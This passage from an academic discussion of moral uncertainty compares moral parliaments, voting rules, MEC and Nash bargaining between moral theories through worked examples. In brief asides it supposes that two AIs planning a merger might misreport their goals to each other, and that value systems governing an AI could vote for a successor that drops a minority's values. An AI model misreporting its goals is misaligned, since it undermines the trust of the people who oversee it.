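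In other respects theories are easier to deal with than people. A voter who knows that a group will rescale everyone's preferences can gain by misreporting her own, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that no normalisation that respects unanimity and avoids dictatorship can prevent this. Theories don't raise this problem, because they cannot lie and a person who misstates one deceives only herself. Broad normalisation also needs a single set of prior probabilities over the options. A morally uncertain person can use her own, but two people may have different ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply only that combining the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities already requires a common set.

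Like people, two AIs planning a merger might misreport their goals, and each has its own estimate of what is likely to happen. But they may not need a common scale. If they bargain directly over the weights in their successor's utility function, rescaling one of their own utility functions only changes the number they write down as its weight. Some bargaining rules also make the unit irrelevant for moral theories, but those rules must specify what happens if the theories' delegates fail to agree.

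## Letting delegates negotiate and vote

Delegates can make a deal without agreeing on a common scale of value, because each needs to know only how their own theory ranks the options and the gambles between them. A theory's power comes from its number of seats, which depends only on credence in that theory, so it gains no influence by treating every decision as momentous.

Bostrom described the moral parliament publicly in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). He and Ord had found no general way to weigh rival theories against each other, and he offered the parliament as a metaphor that was "a bit under-determined" but seemed roughly right. In his example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The parliament mostly serves the person's own interests, but the utilitarian delegates prevail on the issues they care about most. The person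 might therefore give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comment in which Bostrom ruled out blackmail between delegates. He admitted that he had not fully specified this restriction and had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord published the first formal version of the model in 2021. They chose a voting method but left the agenda largely to common sense.

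### Seats, motions and votes

In a parliament of 100, a moral theory gets one delegate for each percentage point of credence. A theory with 12.5% credence would need 12 and a half delegates, but in a parliament of 1,000 it gets 125. The delegates then receive a motion, which is a list of options such as Abdullah's four grants. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, add new options to the list, or agree to back a compromise. Finally, each delegate votes for one option in each motion.

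Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances voting, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Amar (1984) had proposed nearly the same method for choosing legislators, as a thought experiment in which one ballot is drawn at random, so a candidate with 60% of the vote has a 60% chance of the seat. If the delegates make no deals, the result is a random dictator, a lottery in which each theory gets its first choice with a probability equal to its credence. Newberry and Ord avoid that name because their delegates bargain first and may vote for an option that is nobody's first choice.

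The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to bargain. Suppose Abdullah's credence is 0.6 in the all-species view and 0.4 in the humans-only view. Under majority rule, the 60 all-species delegates would fund the vegan leaflets (a2). Under proportional chances, they face a 40% chance of the cash transfers (a1). Their expected score is then 16 (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10), and the humans-only delegates' is 4. The 40 humans-only delegates offer to vote for the disease eradication (a3) if 20 all-species delegates join them. With 60 votes for a3 and 40 for a2, the expected scores rise to 17 for the all-species side and 5.4 for the humans-only side, so both accept.

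Deals are possible even when the seats are split 90 to 10. Without a deal, the majority expects 19 and the minority expects 1. If the 10 humans-only delegates switch to a3 and 5 of the other 90 join them, those expectations rise to 19.25 and 1.35.

Nobody votes for the migraine research (a4) in any of these deals, so the parliament avoids the problem that a4 caused for normalised scores. But this depends on the ban on blackmail. With a 60 to 40 split, the humans-only delegates could threaten to vote for a4, which they rank no lower than the leaflets. Carrying out the threat would reduce their own expected score from 4 to 0 and the other side's from 16 to −8. The all-species delegates would do better to give in and fund the cash transfers, which they score at 10.

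### Bargaining under a false belief

A lottery will sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Bostrom's sketch has the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the person then takes whichever option got the most votes. Newberry and Ord adopt this rule, which is supposed to keep the incentive to compromise without the risk of an unpopular option winning by chance.

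Whether it works depends on the deal. If the all-species side has 60 seats and the humans-only side has 40, both expect to gain from a deal in which all the humans-only delegates move to a3 and 5 to 39 all-species delegates join them. If more than 10 join, a3 has a majority and Abdullah funds the disease eradication. If fewer than 10 join, the leaflets still have a majority and the humans-only side gets nothing. When the split is 90 to 10, every deal of this kind that both sides expect to gain from leaves the leaflets with at least 81 votes. The majority then gets exactly what it would have got by ignoring the minority, although Newberry and Ord say that the device still resists the tyranny of the majority.

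With several motions, the majority can lose out. Bostrom's 90 egoists and 10 utilitarians might face ten motions. The egoists care equally about all ten, while the utilitarians care almost exclusively about the last. The utilitarians could give the egoists their 10 votes on each of the first nine motions in return for 45 egoist votes on the tenth, which the utilitarians would then win by 55 to 45. The egoists think the trade adds a total of 90 percentage points to their chances of winning the first nine motions and takes away only 45 on the tenth, but they would have won the first nine anyway.

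The false belief can also make the result depend on how finely the options are divided. Newberry and Ord point out that 90 utilitarian delegates have the same power whether they represent one theory or ten variants that agree about the choice at hand. That is true in a lottery, but in the final count, several versions of an *option* can split the vote. Suppose 60 delegates favour cash transfers, and the motion lists ten equally good districts separately. Delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to agree on a district, because a vote for any of them adds the same chance of a cash transfer. If they split evenly, each district gets 6 votes and the leaflets win with 40. Contributors to the 2014 discussion suggest using approval voting, or eliminating options over several rounds, instead of a single plurality vote.

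Newberry and Ord say that in an imaginary parliament we can stipulate that the delegates don't know the vote won't really be decided by lottery. This wrongs nobody, since the delegates don't exist, but it is harder to say why a person should follow the verdict. One possible reason is that every theory's delegates would accept it. The deception undermines that reason, because they accepted a lottery and got something else. If the reason is only that the procedure tends to give sensible advice, the deception is harmless in itself, but we then have to judge the procedure by that advice, including when the seats are split 90 to 10.

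Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider the same device for their own model. In their example, a person has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. A real lottery would have her push him one time in ten, which one of the three authors finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. If the representatives bargain as if a lottery will decide, and the person then does whatever is most likely to win, she never pushes him. They reply to the charge that this is ad hoc by saying that a theory of what to do under moral uncertainty has to recommend a concrete plan. That is a good reason to want a definite answer, but it doesn't explain why the answer should be the most likely option, or why a minority that traded votes for a better chance should end up with no chance.

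Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would notice such a deception over time, and software delegates that can learn from past votes could notice it too. Two AIs planning a merger would know about it from the start, since in Dai's proposal each checks the construction of their successor. One contributor to the 2014 discussion worries that intelligent delegates would also invent threats and other tricks that nobody foresaw, and suggests giving them a fixed algorithm for accepting deals. Another reports that two workshops in Boston found no voting system that reliably prevents a related problem. If an AI governed by a vote among several value systems can build a more powerful successor, a majority of those systems can vote for a successor that leaves out the minority's values.

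### Compromise without deception

A lottery does not produce compromise by itself. Suppose two theories have equal numbers of seats. Each scores its own favourite at 1 and the other's favourite at 0, and both score a third option at 0.7. If everyone votes for the third option, each side gets 0.7. But if one side votes for its favourite while the other still votes for the third option, the side that switched expects 0.85. If both switch, each expects only 0.5. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, argue that drawing a ballot at random gives voters no incentive to choose a compromise, even if it is everybody's second choice. So Newberry and Ord's argument depends on the delegates being able to make binding deals.

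A voting rule can bind the delegates to a compromise. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) describes a method in which each voter submits two ballots, one for a possible consensus and one as a fallback. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise a randomly drawn fallback ballot decides. If everybody prefers one option to this random dictator lottery and names it as the consensus, nobody gains by switching to another, because that would only bring the lottery back. In Abdullah's case, both sides strictly prefer a3 to the lottery whenever his credence in the all-species view is between 0.1 and 0.5.

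This method involves no deception, but a single delegate can force the lottery by refusing to compromise. The later method from Heitzig and colleagues lets each voter approve a compromise on condition that enough others do, so a group can agree on one without unanimity. Under both methods, someone must actually hold the lottery if the parties cannot agree, or the threat of it would soon stop working.

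### Kira's Dinner

Kira's choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry shows how much a parliament can leave to judgement. With 100 seats, her four views line up as follows:

| View | Delegates | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | pie, then linguine, then curry |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | linguine, then curry, then pie |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | curry, with strong objections to the other two |
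| No Pork | 20 | linguine or curry, never pie |

My Favourite Theory selects the pie and My Favourite Option the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, and they expect MEC to choose it too. The last three groups would bargain against the pie, Animal Welfare would also bargain against the linguine, and no group strongly objects to the curry.

The seat numbers and the first two verdicts follow from Kira's credences. Her credences alone don't lead to the curry under either of the other rules, because MEC still lacks scores and the parliament needs an account of how the delegates would bargain.

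If dinner is the only motion, the delegates seem unlikely to settle on the curry. It is Human Welfare's last choice, so those 40 delegates would lose by any deal that made it certain. Vertebrate Welfare also prefers the linguine to the curry, and the 10 Animal Welfare delegates have little to offer in return for more votes because they would vote for the curry anyway. A deal between No Pork and Human Welfare for the linguine looks easier. For each No Pork delegate who switches from the curry to the linguine, one Human Welfare delegate switches to it from the pie. No Pork gains because pork loses a vote. Human Welfare gains as long as Kira's enjoyment of the linguine would be more than halfway up from the curry to the pie. With this deal, the parliament would favour the linguine, as My Favourite Option does.

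The parliament is more likely to choose the curry if it has other issues to decide. Human Welfare's delegates have little at stake in one meal, so they might trade their votes on dinner for support on something they care about more. Newberry and Ord's verdict may well be right for such a parliament, but they don't specify what else is on the agenda.

### Does MEC favour extremes?

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament captures our intuitions about compromise better than MEC does. They imagine two options, each highly choiceworthy on one theory but barely acceptable on the other. Intuitively, a person should reject both and look for an option in between.

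On a graph with one theory on each axis, options with equal expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate. MEC selects the first option that such a line touches as it slides from the top right towards the bottom left. Newberry and Ord say that the line will reach a compromise before one of the extremes only for a narrow range of slopes.

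Let the extremes be A, at (1, 0), and B, at (0, 1), and let C be a compromise at (*c*, *c*). If the first theory has weight *w*, with the exchange rate included, and the second has weight 1 − *w*, then A scores *w*, B scores 1 − *w* and C scores *c*. At least one extreme always scores 0.5 or more, so MEC never selects C if *c* is below 0.5, which puts C below the line joining A and B. The same is true of any option below that line, symmetrical or not. Some lottery between A and B is better than the option on both theories, so it has a higher weighted sum. That sum is an average of the sums for A and B, so at least one of them must also score higher than the option.

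When C is above the line, the claim that MEC selects it over only a narrow range of credences holds if C is close to the line. If *c* is 0.55, MEC selects C only when *w* is between 0.45 and 0.55, but if *c* is 0.7, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same three options, and the bargaining rule they test selects the compromise over the same range of credences as MEC. Abdullah's a3 is also well above the line between a1 and a2, which is why MEC could select it over a wide range of credences.

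Newberry and Ord say that a parliament which selects an option below the line is formally distinct from every version of MEC. This is true, but their own preferred version would not select such an option by bargaining over a single motion, at least if its delegates value a lottery at its average score. Suppose C is at (0.4, 0.4) and the seats are evenly split. The lottery between A and B is worth 0.5 to each side, so neither side will compromise on C. If the seats are unequal and the first theory has a share *p* of them, the lottery is worth *p* to its delegates and 1 − *p* to the others. Any option that both sides prefer to the lottery must then have scores that add up to more than 1, which puts it above the line.

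The pretended lottery then makes the outcome worse. With 51 seats to 49, the delegates reject the compromise C at (0.4, 0.4) because they prefer the lottery. But the lottery never takes place, and the person does A, which is barely acceptable according to a theory she finds almost as likely as its rival.

### Verdicts that run in a circle

The main theoretical defect that Newberry and Ord find in the parliament is that its verdicts can form a cycle, as they can under narrow normalisation. Suppose three theories have a third of the seats each and rank three options as follows:

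| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A | B | C |
| T2 | B | C | A |
| T3 | C | A | B |

In two-way votes, the parliament chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by a two-thirds majority. A contributor to the 2014 discussion had described the same cycle, and noted that delegates cannot negotiate when a motion has only two options. My Favourite Option also produces this cycle.

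Deciding one motion at a time can also make every theory worse off. Suppose three proposals come up in turn, and each is worth +1 to two theories and −3 to the third, with a different theory losing each time. Every proposal passes by two to one, and each theory ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, when rejecting all three would have left it at 0. The delegates could have seen this if they had voted on all three together. Newberry and Ord accept that the problem disappears if a parliament settles everything in one enormous motion, but they regard that motion as too complex to offer much practical guidance.

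They describe accepting the cycles as almost necessary to avoid fanaticism. Nick Beckstead showed in 2013 that every approach to uncertainty about facts is either reckless about small chances of enormous stakes, problematically timid, or intransitive. Still, a person can object to the parliament's particular flaws. Another example in the 2014 discussion has only two options. One theory says that A is vastly worse than B, and a slightly more probable theory says that A is slightly better. The parliament chooses A. The contributor who raised the case thought this a terrible result and did not think one could dismiss it as artificial, since a person on their deathbed might face just one important decision.

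One proposed remedy is to add dummy bills, which the delegates believe are real but which nobody will carry out. Delegates for the theory with more at stake could then trade their votes on the dummy bills for the votes they need. This requires deceiving the delegates a second time. It also requires someone to write the dummy bills, and their content could settle the real question, since it affects whether the delegates for either theory might have votes worth trading for.

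### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord suggest that the parliament may also be useful for describing its rivals. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is approval voting, where each delegate votes for every option their theory permits. MEC is range voting, where each delegate gives every option a score and the highest total wins. Ways of putting theories on a common scale then become rules for filling in the ballot. Lockhart's method, for example, requires every delegate to use the full range of scores. On this description, Julia's decision to call a retrial came from a parliament that used the Borda count.

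They acknowledge that this could count against the model. If a parliament can reproduce every rule, someone told to consult their moral parliament learns very little. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the proposal "still-underdeveloped". Newberry and Ord add that they can't borrow an accepted solution from politics, as MEC borrows expected utility theory, and that fully specifying the parliament might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. The recasting has some use, because results about voting systems, such as the cycle, carry over to moral uncertainty. But nobody has yet shown which parliaments are equivalent to which rules.

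None of the three translations includes negotiation. The largest party under My Favourite Theory has no need to bargain, and Newberry and Ord have to forbid deals and strategic voting to get the other two rules. The distinctive part of their own proposal is therefore the bargaining, which they leave open. If there are 60 delegates on one side and 40 on the other, they do not say whether 5 or 39 should switch to the disease eradication, or what would make one deal fairer than another.

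## Calculating a Nash bargain between theories

With 60 all-species delegates and 40 humans-only delegates, both sides gain if anywhere from 5 to 39 of the 60 switch to disease eradication (a3). Economists have a standard method, due to the mathematician John Nash, for choosing one deal from such a range, and here it gives 19. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this method to moral uncertainty. They leave out the voting and treat the theories as the bargainers, so a formula determines the terms of the compromise.

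### The product of the gains

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. In his example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. Many swaps would benefit both of them. Nash's solution is the swap with the largest product of gains, in which Bill gives up his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The unit on each person's scale is arbitrary, so these figures don't show that Bill does better than Jack.

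Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put moral theories in the place of people and let them have unequal weights. For two theories, the quantity to maximise is

(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂,

where *u*₁(*a*) and *u*₂(*a*) are the two theories' scores for option *a*, and the exponents *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the person's credences. The numbers *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the theories' scores for the disagreement point, which is the outcome that counts as what happens if the bargainers reach no agreement. Lotteries are among the options, but nothing that scores below the disagreement point on either theory is eligible. With more theories, there is one such factor for each.

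Suppose that disagreement would score 10 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view, the lowest score that any of a1, a2 and a3 gets on each view. The cash transfers (a1) then gain nothing on the first view and the vegan leaflets (a2) gain nothing on the second, so both have a product of 0. The disease eradication (a3) gains 5 on the first view and 9 on the second. At equal credences its product is √45, or about 6.7, and no lottery does better, so Abdullah funds it. He would also fund it if his credence in the all-species view were anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.6, he should hold a lottery with an 80% chance of a3 and a 20% chance of a2.

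This calculation doesn't require an exchange rate between the theories. Multiplying the humans-only column by ten made MEC switch to the cash transfers. In the Nash bargain, the same change multiplies every option's gain on that view by ten, including the gains of lotteries, so at equal credences every product grows by a factor of √10 and the order stays the same. Adding a constant to a column also has no effect, because it raises the disagreement score by the same amount and leaves the gains unchanged.

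The formula also avoids the counting problem that affects My Favourite Theory. If someone divides a 90% credence in utilitarianism equally among ten identical copies, each copy contributes the utilitarian gain raised to the power 0.09. Multiplying the ten factors adds their exponents, giving the same gain raised to the power 0.9. If the ten versions differ slightly, so do their gains, and the result should usually change only a little.

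### Why a product

Nash derived the product from a few conditions on what a reasonable agreement would be like. In the compact form that Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, give them, there are four:

- No available option is better for both parties than the one they agree on.
- Changing the zero point or unit of one party's scale does not change the agreement.
- If the two parties' positions are mirror images of each other, they gain equally.
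- If some options disappear but the agreed one is still available, and the disagreement point stays where it was, the agreement does not change.

The last condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is not the same as Arrow's condition of that name.

Abdullah's grants can illustrate the proof. Since the units are arbitrary, we can measure all-species gains in units of 5 and humans-only gains in units of 9. The disease eradication (a3) then gains (1, 1), the cash transfers (0, 1.11) and the leaflets (2, 0). No option's gains can add up to more than 2, because if some option's did, a lottery with a small chance of that option and a large chance of a3 would have a product above 1, and a3 would not have the highest product.

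A larger, symmetrical menu could include all of Abdullah's options and still contain no pair of gains adding up to more than 2. By the symmetry and efficiency conditions, the parties would have to agree on (1, 1) from that menu. Cutting it down to Abdullah's real menu removes only options that nobody chose, so by the fourth condition they still agree on (1, 1), which is a3.

The fourth condition is the most contested. Nash argued that if two people regard an agreement as fair given a wide range of options, they should be willing to rule out some of the other options in advance. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa replied in 1957 that a party might reasonably lower its aspirations if its best option disappears. A rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaces the condition with a requirement that the agreement reflect improvements in the available options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt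 think the objection about aspirations is roughly as good for theories as for people, but they examine only Nash's solution.

Unequal credences require dropping the symmetry condition, so using credences as the exponents needs a justification. Anbarci and Sun provide one for two bargainers. They keep only the fourth condition, independence, and add a guarantee that each party does at least as well as it would on average in a particular lottery. The lottery picks one party and gives it the best result it could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, while the other stays at the disagreement point. If the lottery's probabilities are the credences, a theory with 30% credence gets at least 30% of the largest gain it could have had. Nash's formula with the credences as exponents is the only rule that satisfies both independence and this guarantee.

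This is a good argument for anyone who already thinks that credence should entitle a theory to a share of the possible gains. Anbarci and Sun were writing about firms, workers and traders with unequal bargaining power, and their theorem can't show that credence is the same sort of thing as bargaining power.

### What happens without agreement

If Bill and Jack fail to agree, they keep what they have. Nothing determines what two moral theories would get without a deal, because their negotiation is a metaphor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as a choice, and judge each candidate by whether the resulting rule gives good advice. The choice matters because a party that would lose little by walking away is in a strong bargaining position.

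One candidate for the disagreement point is the worst result on each theory over the whole menu. For Abdullah this is (−50, 0), which is also the score of the migraine research (a4). In effect, he must assume that he will inject the rats if his theories can't agree. The cash transfers then gain 60 and 10, for a product of 600, and the disease eradication gains 65 and 9, for a product of 585, so the cash transfers win. The humans-only delegates could have achieved the same result in the parliament by threatening to vote for a4. The ban on blackmail was supposed to prevent that, but this disagreement point has the same effect without a threat.

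The second candidate gives each theory its worst score among the options on the Pareto frontier. This is the point (10, 0) used in the earlier calculation, and it makes a3 win. No grant has these scores. They combine the worst that each theory could get from a sensible agreement. Adding or removing a4 makes no difference, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count in this version's favour.

However, an application can be on the frontier and still have no chance of funding. The fifth application described earlier, which scores 21 on the all-species view and −100 on the humans-only view, moves the disagreement point to (10, −100). The leaflets then have a product of 1,000 and the disease eradication only 545, so the leaflets win. This doesn't contradict Nash's fourth condition, which applies only when the disagreement point stays the same, but the condition gives Abdullah little protection if he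 calculates the disagreement point from the menu.

The third candidate is the random dictator lottery, which scores (15, 5) at equal credences. The disease eradication also scores 15 on the all-species view, so its gain there and its product are both zero. The best agreement is a lottery between the disease eradication (a3) and the leaflets (a2). If *s* is the chance of a2, the gains are 5*s* and 4 − 9*s*, and their product is largest when *s* is 2/9. Abdullah should therefore fund the disease eradication with a probability of about 78% and the leaflets with about 22%. This lottery scores 16.1 on the all-species view and 7 on the humans-only view.

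The random dictator is a natural choice for the parliament, because the delegates expect a lottery if they make no deal. With 60 delegates against 40, it scores (16, 4). The product is largest when the leaflets have a chance of about 41%, so 41 all-species delegates should stay with the leaflets and 19 should switch to a3. Credence counts twice, once in the lottery and once in the exponents. If it counted only in the lottery and both exponents were 0.5, 22 delegates should switch. A technical difficulty is that the random dictator has no definite score when one theory ranks two options equal first and another theory scores those two differently.

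Finally, the disagreement point could come from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. If a score of 0 stands for funding nothing, the products are 100 for the cash transfers and 135 for the disease eradication, so a3 wins. But suppose Abdullah's default is to renew last year's grant, which went to cash transfers, because renewing involves the least paperwork. The disagreement point is then (10, 10). Nothing else scores as high on the humans-only view, so he must renew the grant, even if he is 99% confident that animals count. If he had funded leaflets last year, he would have to fund them again.

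The table gives the product of the gains for each option at equal credences. It leaves out the square root, which does not affect how the options rank. A dash marks an option that falls below the disagreement point on one of the views.

| Disagreement point | Scores | a1: cash transfers | a2: leaflets | a3: disease eradication | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst on the frontier | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 45 | a3 |
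| Worst on the whole menu | (−50, 0) | 600 | 0 | 585 | a1 |
| Random dictator | (15, 5) | – | – | 0 | 78% a3, 22% a2 |
| Funding nothing | (0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 135 | a3 |

Abdullah's credences and the theories' rankings are the same in every row. Hänni and Popper (2023) observe in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* that the bargaining approach selects a range of solutions until someone specifies the disagreement point. In this case, the range includes all three serious proposals.

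The disagreement point has this much influence because it determines the exchange rate between the theories' points. Hänni and Popper note that any single Nash agreement also maximises some weighted sum of the theories' scores, though the weights can differ between decisions. When credences are equal, the exchange rate is the ratio of the two theories' gains at the agreement. If the disagreement point is the worst of the whole menu, the cash transfers gain 60 and 10, so a humans-only point counts for 6 all-species points, and the disease eradication cannot win at that rate. If the disagreement point is funding nothing, a3 gains 15 and 9, and the rate is about 1.7.

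So someone who adopts Nash's formula because theories share no unit still has to choose a fallback for when the theories don't agree, and that choice has to fill the role of a shared unit. It may be an easier choice. People can sometimes say what they would do if they never made up their minds, and Abdullah may well say that he would fund nothing. But in many moral decisions there is no such answer, and then it is hard to see why any one fallback should be correct. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose another, in which each theory falls back on its own share of the person's resources.

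### Two options and a weighted coin

The formula has a simple consequence when there are only two options and each theory prefers a different one. Suppose the disagreement point is the worse of the two on each theory. A theory's gain from a lottery is then proportional to the chance that its own favourite wins. If the first theory's favourite wins with probability λ, the quantity to maximise is

λ^*p*₁ × (1 − λ)^*p*₂.

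This is largest when *p*₁/λ = *p*₂/(1 − λ), and since the credences add up to 1, λ must equal *p*₁. The person should therefore toss a coin weighted by credence, as under the random dictator. If Abdullah could choose only between cash transfers and leaflets, he would toss a fair coin, even if the leaflets scored −1,000 on the humans-only view.

This is hard to accept in some cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is morally on a par with cannibalism. She only very slightly prefers the taste of meat. They suggest that she might well do best to abstain, a result they note My Favourite Theory cannot give. But if this is her only decision, the Nash rule is only a small improvement, since under it she should eat the meat with 60% probability.

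The rule can respond to stakes in a more limited sense. Without comparing theories, one can say that a choice matters more than most choices do on one theory, and less than most on another. If the bargain covers several decisions at once, each theory can concede the ones that matter little to it. In their example of two binary choices, the Nash rule favours each theory on the issue where it has more at stake, whereas two separate bargains would produce two coin tosses. The meat-eater's comparison with cannibalism could therefore affect the outcome only if the bargain covered other decisions as well as her dinner.

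A different disagreement point can also replace the coin toss with a definite answer. For two options, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt draw a graph with one theory on each axis and extend the line between the options in both directions until each end reaches the disagreement level of one theory. They then find the credence-weighted point on the extended line. If it lies between the two options, it is the agreement. If it lies beyond one of them, the agreement is that option. In Abdullah's choice between cash transfers and leaflets, taking "funding nothing" as the disagreement point gives an extended line from (20, 0) to (0, 20). At equal credences the weighted point is (10, 10), which is the cash transfers, so he funds them without tossing a coin. The transfers achieve something on both views, while on the humans-only view the leaflets are no better than doing nothing.

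### Splitting a donation or tossing for it

Maximising the product gives the same result as maximising its logarithm, which is

*p*₁ log(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁) + *p*₂ log(*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂).

This looks like MEC, with each theory's gain replaced by the logarithm of the gain. The logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so an extra point matters less when the gain is already large. An investor who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth is averse to financial risk for the same reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the corresponding feature of the Nash rule moral risk aversion. It makes the rule favour options that do reasonably well on every theory over options that do very well on one and badly on another.

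They apply this to James, who has a fixed budget and is torn between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. On one theory the first charity does enormously more good per pound, and on the other theory the second does. Many people in this position feel strongly inclined to split the money. MEC can't explain that inclination if each charity can use the last pound as effectively as the first. Under MEC, James should then give everything to one charity, unless the two come out exactly equal, in which case any division is as good as any other.

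Suppose James has £1 million to donate and 70% credence in the theory that favours fighting poverty. If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst outcome on the frontier, then under the Nash rule he should give £700,000 to the poverty charity and £300,000 to the animal charity. The calculation is the same as for the weighted coin, with shares of the money in place of chances. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant also find it intuitively right to divide a donation in proportion to one's credences in cases like this.

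But under this rule, a weighted coin toss is just as good as splitting the money. If James gives the whole million to one charity, with a 70% chance that it goes to the poverty charity, the gamble gets the same score as the split under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to let a coin toss decide.

They give a second example in which the rule's caution seems misplaced. Suppose two theories have equal credence and a fair coin determines how option A turns out. A scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Option B scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second either way. If the two scales are comparable, MEC is indifferent between A and B. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash rule prefers A, which averages 1.5 on each theory, because the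 square root of the product of the two average scores is 1.5 for A and about 1.41 for B. But whichever way the coin lands, A gives one theory 2 and the other 1, exactly as B does, even though A looks safer.

They conclude that MEC handles James's case better. Either the charities do have diminishing returns, in which case MEC can recommend splitting, or splitting is not really best. They also consider the defence that if thousands of people in James's position each tossed a coin, their total donations would be divided in nearly the same proportions as if everyone had split. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors, and that one should first work out what a single person ought to do.

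The example shows that the Nash rule does not capture the intuition behind splitting, but it is less clear that this favours MEC. Suppose someone offers to add £1,000 to James's pot if he tosses the coin. Both theories now rank the toss above the split, because the expected donation to each theory's preferred charity is 0.1% larger. A rule that still favoured splitting would go against every theory in which James has any credence. So a firm preference for splitting is incompatible with respecting unanimous preferences, as long as each theory values every pound equally. MEC cannot accommodate that preference any better than the Nash rule can.

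### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The best argument for bargaining instead of MEC is that it might prevent fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who thinks that a being's species does not in itself matter morally but is almost certain that insects are not sentient. She reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, which is more than a billion for every human. Even if her credence in insect sentience were one in a million, the expected number of sentient insects would be 10¹³, or over a thousand per person. She follows MEC and so devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving insect suffering, though she remains almost sure that the project is worthless.

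Suppose we describe her doubt as a conflict between a common-sense theory with 99% credence and an insect theory with 1%. She has two options, her ordinary projects (O) and the insect project (I). If the disagreement point gives each theory the value of its worse option, the Nash rule gives the insect project a 1% chance, or 1% of her money if she can divide it. The number of insects makes no difference, because multiplying it by a billion only changes the unit of the insect theory's scale, and the rule doesn't depend on units.

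A theory with 1% credence can still win under other disagreement points. If the common-sense theory is number 1 and the insect theory is number 2, the condition for the insect project to win outright is

*p*₂/*p*₁ > [(*u*₁(O) − *u*₁(I)) / (*u*₁(I) − *d*₁)] × [(*u*₂(I) − *d*₂) / (*u*₂(I) − *u*₂(O))].

The first fraction compares what the common-sense theory loses if the insect project wins with what it would still gain over disagreement. The second compares the insect theory's gain over disagreement with its gain over the ordinary projects. If disagreement is exactly as bad for insects as the ordinary projects are, the second fraction is 1, and the left side is 1/99. So the insect project wins if, on the common-sense theory, the drop in value from the insect project to disagreement is more than 99 times the drop from the ordinary projects to the insect project. If it is 49 times as large,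 the insect project gets a 50% chance instead of winning outright.

This kind of fanaticism therefore arises when disagreement would be very bad on a rival theory, however large or small the stakes are on the insect theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether the condition holds in real cases. It could easily hold if the disagreement point is the worst of the whole menu, because most people's menus include some terrible options. For example, Heiyau could burn down a hospital. On the common-sense theory, this might well be hundreds of times worse than wasting her savings on insects, but on the insect theory it would hardly matter. The insect project would then win unless she could also do something far worse for insects than ignore them. The frontier version excludes the hospital fire because both theories rank it below her other options.

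The insect theory can also benefit from a disagreement point that already favors it. If Heiyau would spend half her money on insects by default, the theory could veto any agreement that gave them less.

Heiyau's case shows another weakness in the formula. It limits the influence of a theory with a low credence, but not the influence of an unlikely possibility within a theory, because each theory scores gambles by their average. Whether insects are sentient seems to be at least partly a factual question. If it is entirely factual, Heiyau may have just one moral theory, which counts all sentient creatures equally and multiplies the number of insects by their chance of being sentient. Insects then dominate that theory's scores, and there is no other theory to bargain with. She would get the 1% answer only if her doubt were about which creatures matter morally. She would therefore need to know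 which kind of doubt she has before she could decide what to do. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord found this requirement bizarre in their example of the woman who wonders whether chickens are persons.

It is also uncertain whether a rule should avoid fanaticism at all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that every way of avoiding it has a drawback. Suppose you have a ticket that is certain to save one life, and someone offers to exchange it for one with a 99% chance of saving ten lives, which seems a clear improvement. Each later exchange they offer also multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 1,000 exchanges you have about one chance in 23,000 of saving 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives, and with enough further exchanges the chance becomes as small as you like.

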